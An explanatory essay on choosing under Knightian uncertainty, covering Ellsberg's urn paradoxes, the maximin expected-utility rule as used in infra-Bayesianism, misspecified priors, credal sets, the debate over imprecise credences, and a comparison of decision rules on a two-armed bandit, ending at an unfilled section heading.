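# Choosing by worst-case expected utility when the environment is unknown: Knightian uncertainty, the maximin rule and Newcomb's problem

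## The problem: choosing without knowing the environment

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, a firm, a machine) should choose when the result depends on facts the agent does not know. In the standard method, the agent assigns a probability to every way the facts might be and takes the option with the best average result under those probabilities. An agent with no good grounds for the probabilities can use a rival method. It lists the possibilities it takes seriously without weighting them, works out how well each option does on average under each possibility, and takes the option whose lowest average is highest. Statisticians and economists have studied this worst-case rule since the mid-twentieth century. In 2020 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and choice built on the rule.

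Introducing an interview with Kosoy, the host of the podcast AXRP (2021) described the difficulties that the theory addresses. The truth about an agent's environment may lie outside every hypothesis the agent can consider. The environment may also contain something that can simulate the agent and that treats it well or badly now depending on what the agent would do later. The simplest examples are two puzzles much older than the theory, one about an urn of coloured balls, where probabilities are missing, and one about a pair of boxes, where the agent's choice is predicted.

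### Risk and uncertainty

Uncertainty that cannot be expressed in probabilities is usually called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases in which one knows how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, and "uncertainty" for cases in which one does not. This knowledge can come from calculation or from records. Anyone who accepts that a die is perfect can calculate the chance of a six without throwing it. An insurer cannot deduce from first principles how many buildings in a town will burn next year, but can estimate the number from past fires. A champagne maker who knows what share of the bottles will burst can treat the breakage as a fixed cost. Under uncertainty, there is no group of similar instances to count, generally because the situation is close to unique. Knight used this distinction to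 explain profit, arguing that competition turns any chance people can measure into an ordinary cost, so profit has to come from chances they cannot measure.

Decision theorists now use "Knightian uncertainty" for any uncertainty over possibilities to which an agent assigns no probabilities. Knight himself thought the distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty mattered a great deal to the organisation of an economy, but made no difference to what a person does in a single isolated case. He imagined an urn of red and black balls. One man knows that there are three red balls to every black one, while another knows only that the urn holds both colours. If the second man has to bet, Knight thought, he can only act as though the chances were equal.

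### Environments, policies and a single prior

To test Knight's claim, we need a precise account of what it means to act on probabilities. Suppose an agent alternates between acting and observing. A *history* is the record of its actions and observations so far. An *environment* is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next observation, given the history and the agent's action. A *policy* specifies what the agent does after every possible history. *Utility* is a number, U(h), that measures how good a complete history h is by the agent's own standards.

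An agent bets on red or black, sees someone draw a ball from an urn with balls of three colours and put it back, and then bets again. The urn's contents determine the environment. A policy specifies a bet at the start and after each of the six combinations of first bet and colour drawn. These seven choices give 2⁷ = 128 policies. Only 16 differ in what the agent could end up doing, because each policy also contains instructions for histories that its own first bet rules out. One of the 16 is "Bet on red, then switch to black if black is drawn, and otherwise stay with red."

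A policy π and an environment e together give every complete history a definite probability. The expected utility of the policy in that environment is the average

EU(π, e) = Σ P(h | π, e) · U(h), summed over all complete histories h.

An agent that does not know e can add a *prior*, which is a probability ζ(e) for each candidate environment, fixed before any observation. Expected utility maximisation then tells it to choose the policy that maximises

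Σ ζ(e) · EU(π, e), summed over all candidate environments e.

In this sum, doubt about which environment is real counts the same as chance within an environment. For a single bet on black, an even chance of 60 black balls or none is worth exactly as much as a certainty of 30. The method also works best when the true environment is among the candidates, an assumption called realizability.

### Ellsberg's urn

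Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes choices that do not fit Knight's view of conduct. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in a ratio that the chooser does not know. The people he asked were typically indifferent between betting on red and betting on black within either urn. Yet most of them preferred the known urn whichever colour they were betting on. These preferences cannot reflect consistent beliefs about probability, because red and black cannot both be more likely in the known urn than in the unknown one. Seeing a small sample from the unknown urn, with equal numbers of each colour, made people somewhat less reluctant to bet on that urn, but the pattern remained.

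Ellsberg's other example uses only one urn, which contains 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. The chooser compares bet I with bet II, then bet III with bet IV.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg reported that people very often prefer I to II and also prefer IV to III. A smaller number prefer II to I and III to IV.

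Suppose someone with the usual preferences had a prior. Let $100 have utility 1 and nothing have utility 0, and let b be the number of black balls she expects on average under her prior. Bet I is worth 30/90 and bet II is worth b/90, so she prefers bet I only if b is below 30. Bet III wins on the 30 red balls and on the yellow balls, of which she expects 60 − b, so it is worth (90 − b)/90. Bet IV is worth 60/90, so she prefers it to bet III only if b is above 30. No prior meets both conditions, however she spreads her probability over the 61 possible urns, because only the average enters the calculation. Risk aversion cannot explain her preferences either, because all four bets have the same two payoffs.

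Suspecting that the organiser has stacked the urn doesn't explain the usual pattern if the contents stay the same for both questions. A person who expects few black balls should prefer I to II and then III to IV. A prior can produce the usual pattern only if she believes that the organiser will change the contents to make whichever bet she picks less likely to win.

The usual preferences violate an axiom of the statistician L. J. Savage, who had shown that anyone whose choices satisfy a short list of conditions behaves as if maximising expected utility under some prior. They violate his *sure-thing principle*, which says that if two options pay the same amount in some event, the size of that amount should not affect the choice between them. Bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow, bets III and IV both pay $100 on yellow, and the two pairs are otherwise identical. The principle is intuitive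 because the choice within each pair makes no difference if yellow is drawn, and both pairs offer the same payoffs if any other colour is drawn. Someone with the usual preferences can reply that the yellow payment changes how much she knows about her chances. With that payment, bet IV has a known 2/3 chance of winning, while bet III's chance could be anything from 1/3 to 1.

Ellsberg's evidence was informal. He called for controlled experiments and cited one by J. S. Chipman, almost identical to his two-urn comparison, that supported him. Among the people Ellsberg asked, the economists Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu followed the axioms, or said they would. Others violated the axioms, reconsidered with the axioms in front of them, and still wanted to keep their choices. Savage himself was in this group when Ellsberg last asked him. So some people who understand the mathematics well keep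 these preferences after reflection. Ellsberg admitted that he shared them, but left open whether they are rational.

### The maximin rule

The chooser knows that the chance of red is 1/3. She also knows that the chance of black, p, is between 0 and 2/3, and that the chance of yellow is 2/3 − p. Suppose she puts no weights on the possible values of p and judges each bet by its lowest expected utility over the whole range.

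| Bet | Expected utility | Lowest value | Where the lowest value occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1/3 | 1/3 | every p |
| II | p | 0 | p = 0, no black balls |
| III | 1 − p | 1/3 | p = 2/3, no yellow balls |
| IV | 2/3 | 2/3 | every p |

Under the maximin rule, bet I beats bet II because its minimum expected utility is 1/3 rather than 0, and bet IV beats bet III by 2/3 to 1/3. This matches the usual pattern of choices. Ellsberg set the utility of $100 at 6, which gave minima of 2, 0, 2 and 4 for bets I to IV.

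In general, the *maximin rule* tells an agent that holds a set E of environments to choose the policy π that maximises

min { EU(π, e) : e ∈ E }.

Economists call this maxmin expected utility, or MMEU, and Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived it from axioms in 1989. A set of probability distributions is called a *credal set* if it is closed and convex, meaning that it includes its own boundary and every mixture of its members. The range of distributions over colours in Ellsberg's urn is a simple example. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy and Appel now recommend over their own 2020 posts, states the same rule with the sign reversed. It uses losses instead of utilities, so the rule becomes "minimax" and picks the policy whose largest expected loss is smallest.

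The maximin rule takes the minimum over expected utilities, not over outcomes. All four of Ellsberg's bets can pay nothing, so a rule based only on the worst payoff would rank them equally, and Ellsberg rejected it as an explanation for that reason. The maximin rule still averages over chance within each environment in the ordinary way, and it adds caution only where the set of environments leaves a probability open. Bet IV loses one time in three whatever the urn contains, so the rule values it at 2/3 of a sure win. An agent that follows the rule can cross a road, although a car might hit it, as long as every environment in its set makes an accident improbable enough.

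In their posts, Kosoy and Appel attribute the minimum to an imagined adversary, "Murphy", who looks at the agent's policy and then picks the worst environment in the set for that policy. Murphy is only a way to picture the minimum, so an agent can use the rule without believing that anything in the world is hostile. In Ellsberg's example, nobody tampers with the urn. The worst environment can change with the policy. Murphy picks an urn with no black balls against bet II and one with no yellow balls against bet III. A single prior assigns the same chances to the colours whichever bet is offered, so it cannot reproduce Murphy's choices. Ellsberg had also noticed that the weights an observer could infer from the agent's choices shift with the payoffs, so they cannot be probabilities in Savage's sense. He described his chooser as conservative rather than pessimistic, because she does not expect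 the worst but acts as though it were somewhat more likely than her best estimate implies.

"Somewhat" is Ellsberg's own qualification, because he found the pure rule too severe. To look at nothing but the minimum is to throw away whatever evidence one has about which members of the set are more plausible. He proposed a compromise score,

ρ × (expected utility under the best single estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected utility over the set),

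where ρ, between 0 and 1, measures confidence in the estimate. With equal numbers of black and yellow balls as the estimate and ρ = 1/4, the four bets score 2, 0.5, 2.5 and 4 on his scale, and the usual preferences remain.

The two rules can disagree if red balls are removed from the urn. Under the pure rule, a bet on red beats a bet on black as long as one red ball remains, because the number of black balls could be anything from 0 to 60. Under the compromise with ρ = 1/4, the bet on black is better once fewer than eight red balls are left. With seven left, the bet on red scores 7/67 and the bet on black scores a quarter of 30/67, or 7.5/67. According to Ellsberg, people do switch to black at some point, though many accept slightly worse known odds before they do.

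This counts against the pure maximin rule less than it seems to, because the rule gives exactly Ellsberg's scores when applied to a narrower set of distributions. Each distribution in the narrower set is a mixture of one from the original set and the best estimate, with the best estimate given weight ρ. For the original urn with ρ = 1/4, the chance of black then runs from 1/12 to 7/12 instead of from 0 to 2/3. Much of the rule's severity therefore comes from the choice of set, and a user who finds its advice absurd should check the set before blaming the use of the minimum.

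### Newcomb's problem

The mix of balls in Ellsberg's urn does not depend on what the chooser is disposed to do. The definition of an environment assumes the same independence, because the next observation may depend on the history and the agent's action but not on the rest of the agent's policy. This assumption fails when the environment contains a good predictor of the agent. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

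An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. Before the agent chooses, a predictor with an excellent record has forecast the choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected the agent to take both. The agent knows all of this, and nobody will change the contents before the choice.

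Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. That means taking both boxes for the extra $1,000, because the choice can no longer change what is in the opaque box. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that is the best news about the outcome. That means taking only the opaque box, since doing so is strong evidence that it is full. Updateless decision theory recommends the action prescribed by the policy that would have been best to adopt before observing anything. It also recommends taking only the opaque box, because the forecast depends on the policy.

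Variants of the problem challenge the evidential answer as well as the causal one. In *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, Gelb considers several of them in a setting where the agent faces the same problem repeatedly. She argues that infra-Bayesian decision theory leads to optimal choices in cases where causal and evidential decision theory fail. Her general result holds when the problem satisfies a condition she calls pseudocausality.

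## Deciding what gets a prior and what gets only a set

The description of Ellsberg's urn gives the probability of drawing red but not of drawing black or yellow. Outside such puzzles, an agent has to decide for itself what gets a prior and what gets only a set of probabilities, and different decisions can lead to opposite choices from the same facts. Putting a prior on everything would be simplest, but the main argument against it is that an agent is smaller than the world it lives in, so none of the hypotheses it can hold is the full truth about that world.

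### Priors that leave out the truth

Bayesian learning works well when an agent's prior covers a countable list of hypotheses and gives the true one any probability above zero. Such a prior has a *grain of truth*, and the agent is in the realizable setting. A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins shows that the agent's predictions come to match the true probabilities of what it observes, provided it keeps to the same policy. If the true hypothesis has probability zero, the prior is *misspecified* and the theorem does not apply.

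A misspecified prior can do anything from no harm to lasting harm. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) shows this with an agent that predicts coin flips. The agent assumes that the coin has a fixed bias and initially treats all biases as equally likely. After h heads in n flips, it assigns probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) to another head, which is Laplace's rule of succession. If the coin does have a fixed bias, this probability converges to it. If heads and tails strictly alternate, the prior is misspecified, but the probability converges to 1/2, and no other fixed bias would predict the flips better.

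The agent gets into trouble when the results arrive in runs that double in length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. After seven flips it has seen five heads and gives another head a probability of 6/9, just before eight tails in a row. It then gives tails 11/17, just before 16 heads. More data only makes it more confident. After 2,047 flips, its posterior for the coin's bias is centred on 2/3 with a standard deviation of about 0.01, so it is practically certain that the coin favours heads. The next 2,048 flips are all tails, after which it is just as certain that the coin favours tails.

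Adding the doubling pattern to the list of hypotheses would fix this case, but any list will fail on some other sequence. For any prior that gives a definite probability to each next bit, there is a sequence in which the next bit is always the one the prior makes less likely. An agent with that prior mispredicts every bit. Producing the sequence takes little more computing power than the agent uses, because a machine only has to compute each of the agent's forecasts and output the opposite bit.

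Gelb calls the underlying limit *irreflexivity*, meaning that an agent cannot specify a hypothesis more computationally complex than itself. The real world contains the agent, so the agent cannot describe it exactly. On AXRP, Kosoy described Bayesian agents as dogmatic because they can only work with hypotheses of low computational complexity, and so believe with probability one that the world has low complexity too. Spreading the prior over more distributions doesn't help, because they average into a single distribution, which the agent must still be able to compute.

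One of Gelb's readers objected that learning does not always require an agent to simulate its hypotheses. Suppose an unknown function assigns a number to every network. The learner knows that the function gives either the size of the largest group of nodes that are all connected to one another, or the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both numbers are infeasible to compute for large networks in general. But the learner can identify the function by asking about a single network in which every node is connected to every other, because the answer is the total number of nodes in the first case and 1 in the second. Kosoy granted the point but called it mostly immaterial. To restore realizability, someone would have to find a class of hypotheses that people can write down in practice, that an agent can feasibly learn, and that includes an exact description of the universe.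 She finds it extremely implausible that such a class exists.

### Describing only part of the world

With a set, an agent can commit to a claim about one part of the world and leave the rest open. In Kosoy's example on AXRP, the world is an endless sequence of bits, and the hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is 0. The set contains every probability distribution under which those bits are certain to be 0. The odd-numbered bits can follow any pattern, including one that no computer could generate. An agent that holds this hypothesis can win every bet on the even bits without modeling the odd ones.

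No prior over the members of this set expresses the same belief, because averaging them always produces predictions about the odd bits too. Even the prior that looks most like ignorance, which treats each odd bit as a fair coin flip, implies that between 400 and 600 of the first 1,000 odd bits will almost certainly be 1s. Someone who knows nothing about where the bits come from has no grounds for that confidence.

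A set of distributions can also combine chance with ignorance. Suppose each even bit comes from a coin that gives 1 with probability 0.7, whatever came before, while the odd bits come from an unknown source. A ticket costs 0.6 and pays 1 if the next bit is 1. For an even bit, the expected gain is 0.1 under every distribution in the set. For an odd bit, it could be as low as −0.6. An agent following the maximin rule therefore buys tickets for the even bits and declines the others. If it did not know the coin's bias, it could put an ordinary prior on the bias and still put no prior on the odd bits.

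Gelb applies the same division to a contest with a cleverer opponent. There are two yes-or-no questions, and all four combinations of answers are equally likely. The opponent, Omega, chooses which question to ask. The player can say yes, say no or decline to bet. A right answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Omega is good at predicting both the true answers and what the player would say.

Bob, a Bayesian, has a single distribution over the answers and Omega's choice. Whichever question comes up, he gives one of the two answers at least an even chance of being right, so he expects to gain at least five cents and always bets. But he has only a 1/4 chance of being right on both questions, and otherwise Omega can choose one he will get wrong. Bob therefore loses an average of 47.5 cents a round (0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1). He could avoid the loss by believing that his answer influences the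 truth, but that would be an odd belief about cause and effect.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, assigns probabilities to the answers but not to how Omega chooses between the questions. Her set contains every joint distribution in which the four combinations of answers are equally likely. For any plan that involves betting, some distribution in the set has Omega picking the questions she gets wrong, so the plan's lowest expected payoff is negative. Declining pays zero under every distribution, so she declines. If Omega chooses by tossing a coin, declining costs her five cents a round.

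### Building the set

An agent builds a set from constraints, which are claims about the environment that it is willing to assert. If an urn of 100 balls holds no more than 25 red ones, the chance of drawing red is between 0 and 1/4, and the agent keeps every distribution in that range. To assert two constraints together, it keeps only the distributions that satisfy both. To assert that at least one of them holds, it combines the two sets and adds the mixtures of their distributions. Kosoy regards these operations as a kind of logic in which an agent could write its hypotheses. Constraints can also come from data. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) proposes inferring a credal set from several training sets, because the process that generates the data may vary.

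When events repeat, the agent has to decide what to treat as fixed. Suppose it has to predict the flips of a coin it knows nothing about. If its set contains one environment for each possible bias, past flips are informative, and predicting by Laplace's rule does well in the long run whatever the bias is. If the set instead allows the bias to change before every flip, past flips carry no information and no strategy helps. In ordinary speech, "a coin of unknown bias" could describe either set.

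Next, the agent adds any mixtures and limits its list needs to become a credal set. If it considers two environments possible and has no view on which is likelier, it has no reason to rule out a coin toss between them. Suppose someone knows that an urn is either at most a quarter red or at least three quarters red. A coin toss between an urn that is a quarter red and one that is three quarters red gives red a chance of 1/2, which lies in the gap between the two ranges. Filling the gap does not affect any choice, because a policy's expected utility in a mixture is an average of its expected utilities in the environments being mixed, and an average cannot be lower than the lowest value in it.

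The agent can then drop any environment that, whichever policy the agent follows, behaves like some environment already in the set. Suppose there are two actions and two outcomes, each labelled 0 and 1. One environment always produces outcome 0, another always produces outcome 1, and a third copies the agent's action. The copying environment behaves exactly like the first if the agent's policy is to take action 0, and exactly like the second if the policy is to take action 1. It therefore never changes a policy's lowest expected utility, and the agent can leave it out. This works because a policy fixes the agent's action in advance. An agent that tossed a private coin could distinguish the copying environment from the other two, but Kosoy and Appel treat any coin that the agent uses as part of the environment.

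After this pruning, we only need to know the set of distributions over histories that each policy might lead to. Infra-Bayesians call the function from policies to these sets a *causal law*, and causal laws are the theory's hypotheses.

A set can be too wide to give any guidance. If it includes an environment in which the agent gets the lowest possible utility whatever it does, every policy has the same worst case, and the maximin rule can't rank them. To be useful, the constraints on the set have to limit how the environment can respond to the agent's actions. A chess player who assumes only that the next position will be legal can't compare her moves, because positions in which she is checkmated are also legal.

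Slightly narrower sets can lead to bad choices instead of ties. For example, an agent may have to choose between slot machines while a meteor could come through the ceiling at any moment. Its single unweighted set includes environments with the meteor and environments without it. Every policy has its lowest expected utility in an environment where the meteor strikes, and the choice of machine makes no difference there. Only actions that are worth something in the last minutes of life raise the minimum, so the agent spends its time saying goodbye.

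The minimum over the set is a guarantee only if the set contains the true environment, so an agent whose set is too narrow has the same problem as a misspecified Bayesian. An agent that is sure a coin lands heads between 40% and 60% of the time will pay 35 cents for a ticket worth $1 on heads, since it expects to gain at least 5 cents. If the true chance is 20%, it loses 15 cents a ticket on average. A set with only one member is equivalent to a single prior.

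### A prior over several sets

An agent does not have to choose between one wide set and one narrow set. In infra-Bayesianism, it can hold many sets at once, each expressing a different property that the world might have, and put an ordinary prior over them. If ζ(i) is the prior weight on the set Eᵢ, the agent chooses the policy π that maximises

Σ ζ(i) · min { EU(π, e) : e ∈ Eᵢ }, summed over all the sets.

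The two-level form assumes the worst within each set and averages across the sets. On AXRP, Kosoy explained that this is equivalent to using one combined set, which contains every mixture made by taking one environment from each set and weighting them by the prior. The choice from one set does not restrict the choice from another, so the lowest expected utility in the combined set equals the weighted average of the separate sets' lowest expected utilities. The two-level form is therefore still an application of the maximin rule.

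Kosoy accepts a prior over sets of environments, despite rejecting one over single environments, because the agent's list probably contains some useful property that the world has, even though it contains no exact description of the world. She suggests picturing an ideal prior that favours simple hypotheses but is too demanding to compute. The agent replaces each hypothesis in that prior with a rougher, manageable set that includes it, and gives the set the same weight. The weight on a set is closer to the chance that the agent can rely on that set's property and on nothing more. It is not the probability of one of several competing alternatives, since several of these properties can hold at once.

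This arrangement keeps hypotheses on which the agent is doomed whatever it does from affecting its choice. If a set with weight δ has the same lowest value d for every policy, it adds δ × d to every policy's score and doesn't change which score is highest. The same holds for a set in which everything turns out wonderfully whatever the agent does. If the slot-machine player gives 95% of its weight to the machines behaving as usual and 5% to a set in which anything might happen, including the meteor, it plays the machines as if the 5% were not there. If goodbyes would still be worth something under the meteor, it says only those that would lose it little in the ordinary case, such as a quick call home.

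A bad scenario in which some actions help cannot drop out in this way, so the weights matter there. Suppose an agent suspects that something hostile in its world could turn any available energy against it. Burning the energy would limit the damage, but would be very wasteful if the world is normal.

| Policy | Utility in a normal world | Utility in a hostile world | Score with a prior of 0.9 on normal | Score with an unweighted set |
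|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act normally | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Burn energy | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.2 |

The agent acts normally with the prior but burns the energy with an unweighted set containing both worlds. If the prior also gave half its weight to a world in which the agent gets 0 whatever it does, the scores in the prior column would fall to 0.45 and 0.105, and their order would stay the same.

The prior does not have to be exact. If the normal world has probability p, acting normally scores p and burning energy scores 0.3 − 0.1p, so acting normally is better whenever p is above 3/11, or about 0.27. An agent that is confident p is at least 0.3 can therefore act normally without settling on an exact value. A realistic agent would also have better policies than these two, such as acting normally and starting to burn energy only if things began to go wrong.

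### The dispute over where to draw the line

In the energy example, moving a single doubt from the prior to the set reversed the choice. The AI researcher Nate Soares criticised the maximin rule on this point in *Knightian uncertainty* (2014). Someone who follows the rule divides her uncertainty into two kinds. She treats one as though an enemy will resolve it, and the other as an ordinary expected utility maximiser would. Soares saw no principled way to make this division, and he devised bets in which the rule's advice looks reckless or absurdly timid.

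Soares also objected that following the rule means treating a gap in one's knowledge as a feature of the world. He thought uncertainty is a fact about the person who has it, so she has no reason to act as if one part of it is bound to turn out badly. He accepted that people's probabilities are imprecise and that they should expect to be surprised. But a Bayesian can allow for this by widening her error bars, and she can play defensively when she has evidence of an adversary. Someone who maximises the minimum always has to play defensively, however well things turn out for her.

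An agent with one fixed, unweighted set can fairly be criticized as endlessly defensive. The criticism is weaker against an agent with a prior over sets, because the prior can include both a hypothesis in which events follow an exploitable pattern and one that places no constraints on the same events. In the example with the bits, such an agent might occasionally bet on the odd bits and stop if it kept losing.

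Kosoy replies to the charge that the division is arbitrary by saying that infra-Bayesians assume the worst only about what is unknowable as well as unknown. An agent can list the possible biases of a coin and learn which is right, so the bias can have a prior. It cannot do the same for processes too complex for it to compute. A Bayesian with limited computing power who puts a prior on those too has to assume that the universe is simple and easy to compute, which is false. Kosoy's agent only has to assume that the universe has some properties that are simple and easy to compute. On this account, the set reflects a limit of the agent's abilities, so it belongs on the agent's map of the world, where Soares wanted uncertainty to be.

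A reply to Soares's post worked out a similar idea in more detail. Probabilities would come from an ideal prior over all computer programs, and Knightian uncertainty from the agent's inability to calculate with that prior. The agent might be able to prove that a policy's expected utility lies between two numbers, but not where between them. But for any record of events so far, some program continues it into a catastrophe. The ideal prior gives such programs very little weight because they are complicated, but an agent that looks only at the worst case ignores their complexity. So even with a principled line between what gets a prior and what gets only a set, the agent would still have to find good constraints. Properties that an agent can handle with limited computation may also be too vague to guide it well, as some readers who are otherwise sympathetic to infra-Bayesianism suspect.

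Other defenders of sets appeal to evidence instead of computation. They argue for *indeterminate credences*, meaning that a reasonable person may decline to judge whether one thing is more likely than another, less likely or equally likely. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni 2026) restates a version of this argument for altruism, in which people are unaware of so many possible consequences of their actions that they cannot compare the actions' total expected value. Kosoy's criterion does not settle such cases, because a person may not know how to weigh conflicting evidence even on a question simple enough to model.

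One argument against forcing a best guess uses an example by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 metre long. Spreading probability evenly over the possible lengths gives a 1/2 chance that a cube's side is at most half a metre. Spreading it evenly over the area of a face gives 1/4, and over the volume 1/8. Nothing known about the factory favours one of these answers over the others. Putting weights on the three answers doesn't solve the problem, because the weights would be just as arbitrary.

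Indeterminacy also differs from a credence of exactly 1/2 in how it responds to evidence. The slightest new evidence should lead someone at exactly 1/2 to consider one side more likely, whereas someone whose range runs from 0.4 to 0.7 may move to 0.41 to 0.71 and still have no view on which side is more likely. Defenders admit that the ends of the range are somewhat arbitrary too, but they consider the range less arbitrary than a single number. Soares had argued that every action is a bet, so people have to turn their uncertainty into a decision anyway. The defenders answer that a person can act on other grounds, such as moral duties, without believing that her action has the best consequences overall. These arguments support using a set but not taking the minimum over it, and many who accept them use a different rule.

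The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2026), in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, defends precise credences against DiGiovanni. He grants that he would not know how to choose a precise number without being arbitrary. But he thinks this shows only that people lack a procedure for finding the right credence, and that the evidence may still support one credence better than any other. He points out that philosophers have no general procedure for finding true answers either, and that giving up every belief for that reason would lead to radical scepticism.

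Chappell also argues that consequences nobody can foresee count neither for nor against an action, so the foreseeable ones should decide. The maximin rule gives the same result if the unforeseeable effects of each action could add anything from −M to M. The lowest value of each action is then its foreseeable value minus M, so the rule picks the action with the higher foreseeable value. When people can see many considerations but are unsure how to weigh them, Chappell says the answer is a judgement call.

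A commenter asked Chappell why anyone should trust him over a double who knows all the same considerations but judges that a nuclear war would be good for the world in the very long run. Chappell replied that no neutral procedure could settle this and that one has to look at the claims and judge. The commenter answered that people's judgement that jumping off a cliff would kill them deserves trust because evolution removed those who thought otherwise, whereas nothing has ever corrected anyone's judgement about the total effects of a war over all future time.

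The commenter has the stronger argument when the goal is to build an agent. Chappell may be right that a best-supported number exists, but a designer cannot put it into a prior without some way of finding it. The evidence for precise numbers also comes from questions with feedback. The best forecasters of geopolitical events give precise probabilities and do significantly better than chance, which is a good reason to use a prior for questions like theirs. Their success is much weaker evidence about questions on which no forecaster has ever had a result to check.

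## Why take the worst case and not another rule

An agent with a set of possible environments still needs a rule for choosing an action. Maximin is one of several rules that need no weights on the environments. An agent could instead choose by the best case, choose by a mix of the best and worst cases, minimize its largest possible regret, or rank two actions only when the ranking is the same in every environment.

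### The rules on one problem

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem simple enough to compare these rules by hand. An agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, or "arms", that pay 1 or nothing on each pull. Arm 1 pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. A mechanism the agent doesn't understand sets both probabilities anew before every pull and may be working against the agent, so past results don't help predict the next one.

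Under the maximin rule, arm 1 is worth 0.3 and arm 2 is worth 0.4, so the agent always plays arm 2 and can expect at least 0.4 a pull. Aryal and colleagues tested only this rule and some Bayesian agents, but we can work out from the two ranges what the other rules recommend.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested in 1951 that an agent could weigh the worst case against the best. In the version given by Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, a survey of such rules, an option's score is

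α × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility),

where α is between 0 and 1. The maximin rule is the case α = 1, and the best-case rule is α = 0. Arm 1 scores 0.7 − 0.4α and arm 2 scores 0.8 − 0.4α, so arm 2 wins whatever α is. The choice of α would matter if arm 1's range were wider, say from 0.2 to 0.9. Arm 1 would then score 0.9 − 0.7α, and an agent with α below 1/3 would play it.

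Savage suggested a rule based on regret, which is the expected reward of the best option in the true environment minus the expected reward of the option chosen. Always playing arm 2 has a regret of 0.3 a pull if the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, and always playing arm 1 has a regret of 0.5 a pull if they are 0.3 and 0.8. The *minimax regret* rule picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest, and here that policy is random. If the agent plays arm 1 with probability q, its regret can reach 0.3(1 − q) when arm 1 is better and 0.5q when arm 2 is better. These are equal at q = 3/8, which limits the regret to 0.1875 a pull, as long as the mechanism can't use the agent's random draw to set the probabilities. This policy guarantees a reward of only 0.3625 a pull, compared with 0.4 for always playing arm 2.

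Regret depends on which other options are available, so adding an option that the agent never takes can change its choice. Suppose only the two extreme pairs of probabilities for arms 1 and 2 are possible, 0.7 and 0.4, or 0.3 and 0.8, and the agent cannot randomise. An agent that minimises its largest regret plays arm 2, because the largest regret is 0.3 for arm 2 and 0.5 for arm 1. If a third arm is added that always pays under the first pair and never pays under the second, the largest regrets for arms 1, 2 and 3 are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, so the agent switches to arm 1. Under the maximin rule, the third arm scores 0 and the other scores don't change, so the agent plays arm 2 with or without it.

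*Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley, 2002), first circulated in 1986, proposes that an agent should prefer one option to another only if its expected utility is higher under every distribution in the set. This *unanimity rule* ranks neither arm above the other, since each is better in some environment. Bewley therefore also assumed inertia, meaning that the agent keeps what it has unless it prefers the alternative. An agent that receives a sure 0.35 a round would give it up for arm 2 but not for arm 1. An agent that receives a sure 0.25 would accept whichever arm it was offered first and then turn down the other.

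Inertia also protects the agent from exploitation. An agent that chose arbitrarily between unranked options might swap arm 2 for arm 1 and then pay a small fee to swap back. Bewley claimed only that inertia is compatible with rationality, not that rationality requires it.

Bewley's unanimity rule and the maximin rule can lead to opposite choices about insurance. Suppose someone faces a loss of 100 with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and full cover costs 20. Under the maximin rule she buys it, because her expected loss could be as high as 30. Under the unanimity rule she stays uninsured, because her expected loss could be as low as 10. Bewley thought this kind of reluctance might explain why many insurance markets don't exist.

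| Rule | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin (lowest expected reward) | 0.3 | 0.4 | Arm 2 |
| Best case (highest expected reward) | 0.7 | 0.8 | Arm 2 |
| Hurwicz with α = 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Arm 2 |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 0.5 | 0.3 | Arm 1 with probability 3/8 |
| Unanimity | Not always better | Not always better | Neither, so keep the status quo |
| Expected reward under a uniform prior | 0.5 | 0.6 | Arm 2 |

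The last row matters for interpreting the experiment. A Bayesian agent has to choose a prior over the ranges before it can act, and Aryal and colleagues gave theirs priors that put all the weight on a single corner of the allowed region. An agent that is certain the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4 always plays arm 1. If they are really 0.3 and 0.8, it loses 0.5 a pull compared with the better arm. The maximin agent never loses more than 0.3 a pull, so its worst-case regret is lower.

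This is a weak test of Bayesian choice, because an agent that starts certain of one pair of probabilities can't learn anything. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would also pick arm 2. The result does show, as they say, that a Bayesian's choice depends on a prior that the ranges don't supply, but it doesn't show that the maximin rule does better than a sensible prior. The minimax regret rule would have beaten every agent in the experiment on worst-case regret, the measure used in the comparison.

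The maximin agent would also stay with arm 2 if arm 1 kept giving rewards more often. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, since an adversary could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its probability of reward once the agent switched. If there is no adversary and the probabilities stay at 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, the agent loses an average of 0.3 per pull.

### Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem

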